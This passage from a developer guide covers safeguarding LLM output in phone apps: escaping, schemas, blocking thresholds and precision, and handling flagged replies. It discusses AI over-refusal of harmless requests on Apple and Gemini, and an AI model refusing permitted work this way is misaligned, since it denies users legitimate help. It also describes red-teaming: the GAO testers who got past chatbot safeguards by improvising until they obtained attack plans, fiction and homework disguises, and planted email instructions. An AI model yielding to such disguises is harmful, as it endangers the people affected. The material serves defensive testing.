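val page = "<p>$safeReply</p>"
```

The opening bracket of the tag becomes `&lt;`, which the web view displays as an ordinary "<". The user sees strange text at the end of the summary, but the phone doesn't contact the attacker. Google recommends this escaping for any model reply in a web view. Escaping also works on streamed replies because it treats each character separately. A filter that removes whole tags could miss one that arrives in two pieces.

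Escaping also disables any formatting in the reply. If the app needs bold text, it can escape everything first and then restore a few harmless tags. If it needs no formatting, an ordinary text field is safer than a web view. OWASP also recommends a *content security policy*, a rule that restricts what a page may load or run. This would limit the damage if a developer forgot to escape a reply.

Each destination for the model's output needs its own protection. Escaping text for a web page doesn't protect a database. For database queries, the app should use *parameterised queries*, which send the command and the model's text separately so that the database never runs the text as a command. A file name from the model could point outside the app's intended folder, so the app should choose the name itself.

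### Schemas and permissions

Free text is hard to check when a reply controls what the app does, so the app can instead require a *schema*, a fixed set of fields with permitted values. A medicine-reminder app might accept only a medicine from the user's list, a time, and a whole number of tablets from one to four. Validation code can then reject an unknown field, a sentence where a number should be, or a dose of 20 tablets.

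Apple's guided generation produces replies that follow a schema, but the app still has to check the values, because a value the schema permits can be wrong. In a medication reminder, for example, two tablets may be within the limits but the wrong dose for the user. The app should therefore take the dose from the prescription the user entered and use the model only to word the reminder.

An app should never run generated code with its own permissions. Phones grant permissions to an app as a whole, so if the mail assistant can read contacts and send messages, any code running inside it generally can too. An attacker who plants one instruction could then use every permission the user has granted the app. If a feature must run generated code, for instance to draw a chart, the code should run in a sandbox that has only the chart's data and no network connection.

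Most apps can avoid running generated code by giving the model a short list of developer-written functions. Google advises making these functions narrow. A function that looks up one contact by name is safer than one that returns the whole address book, because each call exposes less data if the model is hijacked. Google also says an app should always ask the user before sending a message, making a purchase or changing settings. The request should show the actual recipient and text, because "Send reply?" alone wouldn't reveal that a passcode was about to go to a stranger.

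## Setting the blocking threshold and handling blocked replies

A team that has chosen a filter still has to set its threshold and decide what the user sees when the filter blocks a reply. Both decisions depend heavily on how rare harmful replies are.

### Why most blocked replies can be harmless

Suppose a general assistant writes a million replies a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. A filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 950 of the harmful replies. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990, so only about 9% of the replies it blocks are harmful.

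This filter classifies 99% of all replies correctly, which sounds excellent. But a filter that blocked nothing would classify 99.9% correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure when harm is this rare. The share of blocks that are right (the precision) depends on the share of replies that are harmful, *h*, the detection rate, *D*, and the false alarm rate, *F*:

precision = *hD* / (*hD* + (1 − *h*)*F*)

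When *h* is small, cutting the false alarm rate improves precision far more than raising the detection rate does. A higher threshold might have this effect:

| Replies per day | 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 85% detection, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 950 | 850 |
| Harmful, shown | 50 | 150 |
| Harmless, blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 9% | 46% |

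The higher threshold blocks 8,991 fewer harmless replies a day but lets through 100 more harmful ones. It is the better choice only if showing a harmful reply is less than about 90 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may be true of a rude joke, but almost certainly not of a reply that encourages suicide.

Good guards can still have false alarm rates well above 1%. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that scores text for 14 kinds of harm. When each guard was allowed to flag at most 5% of the safe replies in the paper's test, this one caught 93% of the harmful replies and the next best caught about 66%. At those rates, fewer than 2% of the replies blocked in the invented assistant would be harmful. The real share would probably be higher, because the test contains many harmless exchanges on sensitive subjects. The guard is also meant for reviewing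 stored conversations, where a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't keep an answer from a user.

Precision also varies within an app. If one reply in ten is harmful in conversations where the filter has already flagged something, the 95% filter would be right about 91% of its blocks in those conversations. A team might therefore use a stricter threshold for the rest of such a conversation. But the calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to each other, and a filter that wrongly flags a surname will flag it every time the user mentions it.

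### Thresholds by severity, audience and cost

A team can work out a threshold from what each mistake costs. Let *M* be the cost of showing a harmful reply and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. If a reply has probability *p* of being harmful, showing it costs *pM* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *M*/*B*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the app should block any reply with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. The ratios below are invented, but they show how severity and audience can change the threshold:

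| Output | Adults' app: *M*/*B* | Adults' app: block above | Children's app: *M*/*B* | Children's app: block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method for making a chemical weapon | 999 | 0.1% | 999 | 0.1% |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 99 | 1% | 999 | 0.1% |
| Mockery of a named person | 9 | 10% | 99 | 1% |
| Swearing | 1 | 50% | 9 | 10% |

The policy's severity tiers give a starting order for *M*. The harm from a false alarm also varies. Blocking a joke does almost no harm, but someone who has just breathed in fumes from cleaning products may badly need the blocked answer.

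The formula requires a real probability, and a filter's score may not be one. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident. A correction called *temperature scaling* divides the difference between a model's raw numbers for "harmful" and "harmless" by a constant before converting it into a score. A difference of 2 normally gives a score of 0.88, but dividing it by 2 first gives 0.73. Fitting one constant per model cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The correction brings scores closer to real probabilities but leaves the replies in the same order, so the filter gets no better at telling harmful replies from harmless ones.

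Even a corrected score can overstate the chance of harm if harmful replies were more common in the test than they are in actual use. In a test where half the replies are harmful, a well-corrected score of 0.9 means that nine replies with that score are harmful for each one that isn't. In the invented assistant, harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the odds of harm fall to 9 to 999, and a reply with a score of 0.9 would have less than a 1% chance of being harmful.

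Counting mistakes is often simpler than working with probabilities. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to treat the default threshold of 0.5 as a starting point and to choose their own using a labelled sample of their app's conversations. The team can then compare the misses and false alarms at each threshold and pick the one whose mistakes do the least harm.

The rarity of harm can also change which filter is best. In Hu's test, Gemma-2-9B missed 7.5% of harmful items and flagged 27.2% of harmless ones, while GPT-4.1-mini missed 24.9% and flagged 5.7%. With half the items harmful, Gemma would be the better choice if a miss were at least 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. In the invented assistant, where harm is much rarer, a miss would have to be more than 1,200 times as bad for Gemma to be the better choice.

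Separate thresholds for each kind of harm also help because some harms are harder to recognise. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the social network's labels were right 92% of the time for self-harm but only 51% of the time for rudeness. Bluesky moderates people's posts, but an app would probably face a similar difference. The service as a whole had a precision of 84% and caught only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample. That balance might be acceptable for swearing but would be far too lenient for encouragement of self-harm.

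Each extra category adds false alarms. If a guard had 14 categories and each independently flagged 0.1% of harmless replies by mistake, the guard would wrongly flag about 1.4% of them.

### Overblocking on iPhones

Apple's developer forum records many harmless requests that the phone's built-in model or its guardrails blocked. Besides the snooker player and the glucose summaries, developers in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* reported blocks on mainstream political news and any article about a death. One developer building a camping assistant had more than half of the prompts blocked, including questions about purifying water. Another found that a private journal entry about a violent crime against a friend triggered the guardrails.

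The test version that refused to name the capital of France answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that real country names were triggering a rule about politics. The next test version answered both kinds of question.

Some of these failures may have been unrelated to content. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, one developer reported that the share of requests blocked rose from about 10% to 100% after an update. Apple's sample travel planner failed every time, and the same prompt sometimes passed on one attempt and failed on the next. Another developer had trouble only with prompts longer than about 4,000 characters. Apple's engineer suggested removing potentially sensitive words, adding detail to short prompts and reporting harmless ones that still failed.

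Apple's staff apologised for the false alarms and asked for examples. In the thread *Foundation Models*, a second developer reported that a journaling app that worked perfectly on iOS 26 had the same problem as the health app.

These reports can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate, because developers whose apps work have little reason to post. Most of the reports also concern test versions of iOS. They do show which harmless subjects to include in an app's own tests: illness, death, politics, crime and the names of real people and places.

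### Overblocking in Gemini

Evidence about Google's Gemini app is weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a blog post, collects users' complaints about an update in late August 2026. Users said that the app had begun refusing ordinary fiction and role-play, and that mentioning blood could bring up a crisis helpline. One user said the app had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk.

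The blog also reports that the app's rating on Google Play fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. The drop suggests many users disliked something about the update, but it doesn't measure how often the filters were wrong. In one user's 26 tests, explicit images apparently still got through, so the filter may have been missing harmful content as well as blocking harmless requests.

An earlier case shows the harm a false alarm can do. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* describes an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro that appeared to override developers' safety settings. Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, said it affected his work on a platform for trauma victims. An app for survivors of sexual violence has to handle descriptions of sexual violence, and a refusal may reach a user who is in acute distress.

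### Benchmarks for overblocking

Researchers call a model's refusal of harmless requests *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. XSTest and OR-Bench are widely used collections of questions that sound harmful but aren't. XSTest has 250, written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000.

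*PGuard* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compares guards on both collections and on more ordinary conversations. The table shows how often three of the guards flagged harmless replies. Alpaca contains everyday instructions, and WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot.

| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
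| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 21.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 10.4% |

All three filters flagged more replies in real conversations (WildChat) than in everyday instructions, although some of the flagged WildChat replies may really have been harmful. WildGuard looks best here, but this may be partly because it misses harmful replies. On one set of replies, S-Eval, its F1 was 43, compared with 79 for Qwen3Guard.

Qwen3Guard raised fewer false alarms when it judged the reply instead of the request. Averaged over XSTest and OR-Bench, it flagged 10.3% of harmless requests but 1.6% of the replies to them. For example, a question about killing a Python process sounds violent, but the answer is clearly about software.

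The older collections are becoming less useful for testing large models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models on them and found that the models rarely refused. Small models may still over-refuse in specialised work. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small, locally run models refused more harmless requests when the prompt placed them in a legal setting, and that claiming legal authority could make this worse. A developer should therefore measure over-refusal with the app's own system prompt.

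A two-stage filter, in which a slower guard reviews the replies the first guard flags, can remove many false alarms. In the PGuard tests, the second guard reduced the share of Alpaca replies flagged from 0.215% to 0.056%. On a million harmless replies, that would mean about 560 blocks instead of 2,150.

### What to do with a flagged reply

The app doesn't have to treat every flag the same way. An action milder than blocking does less damage when the filter flags a reply by mistake, so it can have a lower threshold.

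| Response | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | Severe harms with no safe version | An honest user gets nothing |
| Write a new reply and check it | Harmless requests with a badly worded answer | It adds delay, and the new reply may also be harmful |
| Give a safe partial answer | Subjects with both harmless and harmful uses | Someone may combine several partial answers |
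| Point to help | Signs of self-harm, abuse or poisoning | It can seem patronising after a false alarm |
| Send it to a person | Reports, appeals and content that users share | It is slow, costly and less private |

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting flagged replies on 1,250 conversations, many of them deliberately harmful. Microsoft's commercial filter flagged about 120 replies. A language model rewrote each one, and the filter checked the new version once. The system blocked any rewrite that the filter flagged again.

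The user saw 117 rewritten replies. People who read them found that the user saw the same number of harmful replies as with blocking alone. The sample is too small to show that the two approaches are equally safe, but rewriting replaced most of the blocked replies with ones that could be shown. Rewriting took about half a second on average on a dedicated server, not counting the time for the original reply or the filter's checks. It would probably take longer on a phone.

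The gain in usefulness partly reflects the scoring. The Microsoft study counted a refusal as useful if it gave a reason and a safe alternative, but always counted a block as useless. Some of the rewrites that scored as useful were therefore better-worded refusals rather than answers. Other rewrites left out support information that might have mattered for safety. An app should add its crisis support information from fixed text after the rewrite, so that the model can't drop it.

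Rewriting a blocked reply until a version passes the filter would be dangerous. If every version is harmful and the filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 10% after one version, 19% after two and 41% after five. Hu and colleagues allow only one rewrite. They also designed their rewriting prompts to get replies past a particular filter, which could produce harmful text that the filter misses, so people should check a sample of the rewritten replies.

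Directing a user to help unnecessarily is one of the least harmful mistakes an assistant can make. If a user asks which cleaning products to keep apart and the conversation contains a faint sign of despair, the assistant can answer and add a crisis number. If the sign is clearer, the policy requires it to withhold the list and show only the number and a few supportive words.

Human review is too slow for a live chat and can require many people. In the invented assistant, the 95% filter flags 10,940 replies a day. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 182 hours, or about 23 people working eight-hour days. The filter with fewer false alarms would need about four people. Reviewers are more useful for the replies the filter is least certain about. Hu found that sending each model's least confident decisions to people reduced errors among the rest, but the benefit varied because some models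 made errors with high confidence.

### The case for partial answers

OpenAI's work on *safe completions* makes the most detailed case for partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) begins with a weakness of training models only to comply or refuse. The researchers asked the o3 model in two ways for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. It answered the version that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The dangerous detail was the same in both, so judging the user's apparent intent gave the wrong result at least once.

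Safe-completion training teaches the model three kinds of reply:

- a full answer to a harmless request
- general guidance without usable detail, when the policy restricts a subject but doesn't ban it
- a polite refusal with a reason and a safe alternative, when even a partial answer would break the policy.

During training, one model scores each reply for safety, *s*, and another scores it for helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

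*r* = *h* × *s*

A complete burglary plan might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. If an explanation of how to strengthen a window scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.6, so training favors it over the other two. Minor violations reduce the reward less than serious ones, so training discourages the worst failures most.

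The researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Human reviewers compared the two models' replies to 2,000 real prompts related to crime and other wrongdoing. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

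The failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of the unsafe replies from GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 is a newer and stronger model, so the training may not account for all of that difference. OpenAI also tested its own method, and its automated helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition. The human reviewers' preference is better evidence because they weren't bound by that scale.

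Partial answers have risks that these tests don't measure. An attacker could combine general guidance from several conversations, as with split tasks. A partial answer may also be the wrong response to someone who has announced a plan to hurt somebody. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse to give such a person even general information it would give others.

An app developer usually can't retrain a cloud model, but can ask it for partial answers in the system prompt or in a rewriting step. A small on-device model may not reliably leave out the right details, so text written in advance is safer for serious subjects. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and safe alternatives, which may suit the most severe harms better.

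### What to tell the user

A good message tells the user what the app won't do and what it can do instead. The home-security app might display: "I can't help plan a way into someone's home. I can explain how to make your own windows harder to force." This shows an honest user what help is still available and reveals almost nothing about the filter.

The message shown in place of a blocked reply shouldn't accuse the user. If only 9% of blocks are correct, an accusation would nearly always be unfair, and suspending an account after one flag would be worse. When planted text caused the problem, the mail assistant should say that an email contained instructions it didn't follow. It shouldn't display the instructions or any link in them.

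A detailed explanation of why the app blocked a reply can help an attacker. Suppose the app reported a burglary score of 0.83, a threshold of 0.80 and the word that raised the score most. The attacker could change that word, see whether the score fell and repeat until the reply passed. If the app reveals only that it blocked the reply, each attempt gives the attacker much less information, but still some, as in CyCraft's rewording test. Limiting repeated attempts therefore still helps.

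Developers need more detail about a blocked reply than users do. One developer in Apple's forum asked for errors that identify the content at fault, so developers wouldn't have to guess. An app that uses a cloud model can record the category, score and filter version on its server and show the user only a broad reason. If the app stores its logs on the phone, a skilled owner of the phone may be able to read them, so detailed logs belong in test versions.

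If a technical failure stops a check from running, the app should say so and offer to try again, because calling "Go to gym at 7PM" unsafe would be false. The app should also keep the user's text after a block. The AI Downside reports that some Gemini users told Google a single flagged message had deleted a whole conversation, and a writer could lose hours of work that way. A button beside the message should let the user report a mistaken block without leaving the app.

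## Testing the filter before release and correcting it afterwards

Setting thresholds on a labelled sample shows only how a filter handles the replies in that sample. To find out what happens when someone keeps trying to get a burglary plan out of the home-security app, the team has to attack its own app before release, a practice called *red-teaming*, and keep testing it afterwards.

### Building the test

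The test should cover every hazard in the app's policy, but child sexual exploitation material needs special care. The *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), from Canada's Media Ecosystem Observatory, tested AI systems on six of the seven kinds of harm in a proposed law and left this one out because of its legal status. An app team shouldn't try to generate such material either, and it needs legal advice before testing for it.

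For each of the other hazards, testers write a plain request and then disguise it in several ways. They might give it a false purpose, turn it into fiction, translate it or spread it over several messages. If the app reads emails or websites, they also plant instructions in them. Because the underlying request stays the same, testers can tell which disguise changed the result.

The test should pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one, so that it also measures false alarms. For example, the request for a plan to enter a neighbour's house could be paired with a question from someone who has lost the key to their own.

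Testers should then type all of this into the app that users will download. A test sent straight to the model skips the system prompt, the output filter and the streaming code, and it may use a different version of the model from the one on the phone. The Observatory used 420 multi-step attacks to test developer services and consumer products. The share of harmful responses ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer service to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer product. These two may use different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure how a finished product changes its model's safety. The Observatory concluded that every app inherits the baseline safety of its model. A developer can strengthen or weaken that baseline, and only a test of the finished app shows the result.

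An app that uses several models needs a test of each, including the cloud model that older phones fall back to. It also needs tests in every language it supports.

Some tests require access that ordinary users lack. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave British government researchers prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. An app team can give its testers a private version with the filter switched off and a log of which layer stopped each attempt. This access helps because a good model produces few harmful replies for the filter to catch. In the invented test of 200 crafted inputs, the model produced only 50 harmful replies and the filter caught 45, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 78% to 97%.

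### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and no harmful output reaches the screen. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − *p*)^300.

An app that fails once in 100 attempts on average would still pass a test of 300 attempts 4.9% of the time, or about one time in 20. By the usual statistical standard, 300 clean attempts rule out attack success rates above about 1%, but not lower rates. For other test sizes, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean attempts.

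A 1% rate may sound acceptable, but attackers can try again. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The table combines the two calculations.

| Clean attempts in the test | Highest success rate the test can't rule out | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
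| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

These limits apply to the test as a whole. If a team divides 300 attempts equally among 12 hazards, each hazard gets 25, and even if all 25 fail, the true success rate for that hazard could still be as high as about 11%. It therefore makes sense to give the most severe hazards far more than an equal share of the attempts.

Rewording a request many times also adds less information than the count suggests, because the versions tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by

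1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 30 requests in ten versions each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 attempts are worth only about 55 independent ones. A clean result would then rule out only rates above about 5%.

An average success rate of 1% can also mean two different things. Every crafted input may work one time in 100, so an attacker has to keep retrying. Or one input in 100 may work every time, so an attacker who finds it can post it online for anyone to use. Testers can tell which is true by running each input several times.

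### Checking the automated judge

A large test produces more replies than a small team can easily read, so teams often have a model judge them. This judge shouldn't be the app's own guard model, because a harmful reply that got past the guard would usually get past the judge too. The measured attack success rate would then be close to zero however bad the filter was.

Even a good judge can distort the result when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge detects 95% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It will flag about 29 replies, nearly three times the true number. If people have measured the judge's detection rate, *D*, and false alarm rate, *F*, they can correct for this:

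true share = (share flagged − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

Here, (2.93% − 2%) / (95% − 2%) gives the correct 1%. The correction becomes unreliable when the true share is much smaller than *F*, because a small error in *F* then changes the answer a lot.

It is safer for people to read every reply the judge flags, which removes the false alarms, and a large sample of the others. Even if they read 300 of the 971 unflagged replies and found nothing harmful, as many as eight harmful ones could remain among the rest. Adding the replies that were hardest for the judge to classify is a good way to look for more. The reviewers should apply the written policy and record disagreements, as they did with its borderline examples. Nguyen and colleagues' test of rarely used languages shows how important this step is.

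### Four covert tests by the US government

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of four covert tests in November 2026, and its *Artificial Intelligence* summarises them. Investigators asked four of the most used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) for help with a crime. Two gave information for a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and two for an attack on the electrical grid. The requests triggered safeguards every time, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got round them with common techniques. Each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours.

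*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the investigators' method in more detail. They posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts drawn from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then obtained the plans by improvising, basing each message on the chatbot's last answer. They had decided beforehand to stop a test once they had potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

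GAO also checked whether the information was useful. Investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies, and visited places the chatbots had suggested. For safety reasons and because time was short, they did not verify every step. GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out, which is a stricter test than whether a reply sounds dangerous.

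An app team can copy much of this on a smaller scale. It can give a few people who didn't build the filter a fixed number of hours to get past it, let them adjust their inputs based on the app's answers, and record how long each took to get a forbidden reply. An expert can then check the most serious results. For the medicine-reminder app, this could be a pharmacist, who would recognise a dangerous dose that a software tester might miss.

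The results themselves are harder to apply to other apps. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that GAO tested each chatbot only once and didn't disclose which chatbot gave which result. One success in one test is consistent with any success rate above 5%. All four companies also told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests in spring 2026. Because every test used a chatbot, the results can't measure how much chatbots help compared with working without one. According to GAO, the information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

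The tests show that a large company's safeguards may not stop a persistent person without special skills. A developer whose app passes open-ended requests to a large cloud model should plan for those safeguards to fail. The tests are much weaker evidence about a small on-device model, which might be unable to assemble a workable plan, or about a story app where children can only choose from a menu. They also don't cover abusive text or insecure code.

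A team should report the share of conversations that end in harm as well as the share of harmful replies. Brinsa reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. That is less than 1%, but GAO still got information it judged viable from the conversations. Those three responses could have contained the worst of that information, or acceptable responses could have been dangerous in combination.

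One company suspended the investigators' account after testing ended, and two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day, but by then the investigators already had the plans. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors.

### ChatGPT's teen accounts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Safety Not Found*, from November 2026, is narrower in product and audience. The campaign group set up four ChatGPT accounts for fictional 13-year-olds in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. According to Tech Times UK, researchers began with 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and illegal drugs. They counted a response as harmful if it encouraged the behaviour, made it seem normal or contained information that could enable it. Responses with enabling information counted as harmful even if they included a warning or crisis number.

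At first, 41% of the prompts got harmful responses. The researchers then retried only the prompts that had got harmless ones, for example by presenting them as homework or fiction, which raised the total to 82%. Because that total covers both rounds, it is higher than the success rate of the retried prompts alone. About 49 of the roughly 71 retried prompts must have succeeded, or about 69%.

Some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second try without any disguise. To separate the effect of the disguise from that of retrying, a team can resend half of the refused requests unchanged and the other half disguised. It should limit both halves to the same number of tries.

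The disguises required little skill or time. The researchers got a farewell note to parents in 57 seconds by saying it was fiction for homework. Tests of any app that children use should include both the fiction and homework disguises, since a child could easily think of them and many children have real homework to ask about. The harmless look-alikes should include genuine homework on eating disorders or drugs, so that the team doesn't stop the disguised requests by blocking health lessons too.

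The study also checked parental notifications, which a test of the model alone would have missed because they exist only in the finished product. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) relays the group's finding that ChatGPT failed to do so in almost all cases. Linked parent accounts received three notifications, two in Ireland and one in Britain. All three were about suicide and self-harm, and none were about eating disorders or drugs.

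The 41% and 82% can't be used to estimate results for other apps, or even what real teenagers see. The researchers chose the prompts to probe three dangerous subjects, and most teenagers' requests are unrelated to them. Results also vary between models from the same company. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (korabench) reports scores up to 53 points apart among one provider's models.

Comparing the study with its predecessor is also risky. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend*, from 2025, found 638 harmful responses out of 1,200, or 53%. The earlier researchers sent their prompts through the developer interface, while the later ones used teen accounts, so the fall from 53% to 41% doesn't show that ChatGPT became safer.

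### Why fixed test sets flatter a filter

GAO's prewritten prompts failed on every chatbot, but its improvised prompts got a plan from each one. A team that had run only the prewritten prompts would have recorded an attack success rate of zero. A prewritten prompt stays the same whatever the app replies, whereas a person improvising can notice which part of a request caused the refusal, change it and continue from whatever the app did answer.

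GAO noted in an earlier report on generative AI that test questions can leak into a model's training data. A model trained on published test prompts may learn to refuse those exact prompts while remaining vulnerable to new ones that work in the same way. An attacker can also look up a public test and avoid everything in it.

A private test set also becomes less reliable each time the team uses it to choose between filters. Suppose 20 versions of a filter all have a true attack success rate of 5%. In a test of 200 attacks, each version would let through about ten, give or take a few. If their results varied independently, the luckiest version would typically let through about five. The team would choose that version and report a rate of about 2.4%, roughly half the true figure. Real versions resemble each other, so the effect would usually be smaller, but it still tends to make the chosen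 filter look better than it is.

To avoid this, the team can use one part of its tests freely while adjusting the filter and save the rest for a single check before release. Once the team has changed the filter in response to that check, the saved tests belong with the first part, and the next release needs new ones. Testers should also spend a fixed amount of time improvising inputs against each major release.

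Fixed tests are still useful for checking whether a change has made the app worse, for example by bringing back an old failure. They are quick, and anyone can repeat them.

### Reports from users

No test includes everything that users will try. Google Play requires apps with generated content to let users report it inside the app. With the user's permission, the reporting button can also send the reply, the messages before it, and the versions of the app, model, filter and operating system. The app should show the user exactly what it will send, because the conversation may contain private details unrelated to the problem.

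User reports give a skewed picture of what goes wrong. Someone who asked for a burglary plan and got it won't report it, and a person whose mail assistant followed a planted instruction may never notice. A classmate who is the subject of a cruel bedtime story may not have the app, so the team also needs a web form or email address that anyone can use. False alarms will probably be overrepresented because they annoy the user. A fall in reports therefore doesn't show that the filter has improved.

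Users may also stop reporting harmful output if nobody answers. In an earlier exercise, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported 20 harmful responses to OpenAI and got a reply about one, as described in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. A small team can at least confirm that it received a report and later tell the user whether the report led to a change.

The provider of a cloud model may also alert developers to misuse. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, the company tells developers when their users try to generate or upload child sexual abuse material, and gives them a chance to ban the user. It bans developers who don't deal with a persistent problem, so someone on the team needs to read these notices promptly.

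### Triage and diagnosis

*Triage* means deciding which reports to handle first. The policy's severity tiers give a starting order, and a report should move up if many people could see the reply or if the cause may still be active. One report that the companion app encouraged self-harm should come before 50 about swearing. A report about a planted email may be urgent even though the first victim lost nothing, if the same email could reach thousands of users.

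The next step is to reproduce the failure, which can take many attempts. If a crafted input works 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 tries won't reproduce the failure. A reviewer who gets five refusals in five tries has therefore learnt almost nothing. If a severe report contains the full conversation, the team should correct the problem even if it can't reproduce it.

The log of which layer handled the reply then helps to identify the cause. Different causes need different corrections:

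| Cause | Temporary measure | Lasting correction |
|---|---|---|
| The team's filter scored the reply just below the threshold | Lower the threshold for that hazard | Retrain the guard on similar replies |
| The reply reached the user before the filter finished | Stop streaming, or switch off the feature | Repair the code that releases text |
| A platform filter missed the reply | Add the team's own check after it | Report the failure to the platform company |
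| The policy didn't forbid the reply | Add an interim rule | Rewrite the policy and relabel affected examples |

For a cloud model, the team should also search any stored conversations for replies like the reported one, because many users may have seen the problem before anyone reported it.

### Adding a rule or retraining

A blocking rule is quick to write and easy to understand. If an app's model keeps recommending a fraudulent website, blocking the address solves the problem within minutes. Blocking a word such as "latch" works less well, because an attacker can describe the latch without naming it.

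Retraining a guard can teach it to recognise a wider group of replies. The team writes variations on the reply it missed and adds similar but harmless replies, so that the guard doesn't learn to block the whole subject. The team should keep a few variations out of the training data to test whether the guard has learnt more than the original wording. Retraining can be fast for a small classifier, such as the one in Singapore's LionGuard 2, but people still need time to label the examples and check the results.

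The team should add every confirmed failure to the fixed test set permanently. Retraining a guard on a new problem can make it worse at an old one, so the team has to repeat all the tests afterwards, including those with harmless content.

A new rule needs to be tested on many harmless replies because even a low false alarm rate affects many replies in a busy app. In the invented assistant that writes a million replies a day, a rule that wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless replies would affect about 1,000 a day. To rule out a false alarm rate that high, the team would need to test the rule on about 3,000 harmless replies with no false alarms. With little extra work, it can run the rule without blocking anything on replies the app has already written, if users have agreed to that.

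### Retesting after an update

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced its Teen mode in August 2026. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others failed, and some got worse after the launch, although Teen mode was meant to make ChatGPT safer. The Institute could detect this decline because it had also tested ChatGPT before the launch.

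App teams should repeat their tests whenever the model, the filter, the system prompt or the phone's operating system changes. Beta versions of iOS and Android let them start testing before most users get the update. If a cloud provider lets developers stay on a model version, the team can test the replacement before switching. If the provider can change the model without notice, a small daily test will reveal large changes.

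Running the same inputs before and after the change makes small differences easier to interpret. Suppose an app let through four of 200 crafted inputs before an update and 11 afterwards. The totals alone are weak evidence, since luck could explain the difference. But suppose only nine inputs gave a different result, with eight getting worse and one getting better. If the update had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The team can also read those nine replies to look for a common feature.

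### Conversations the developer never sees

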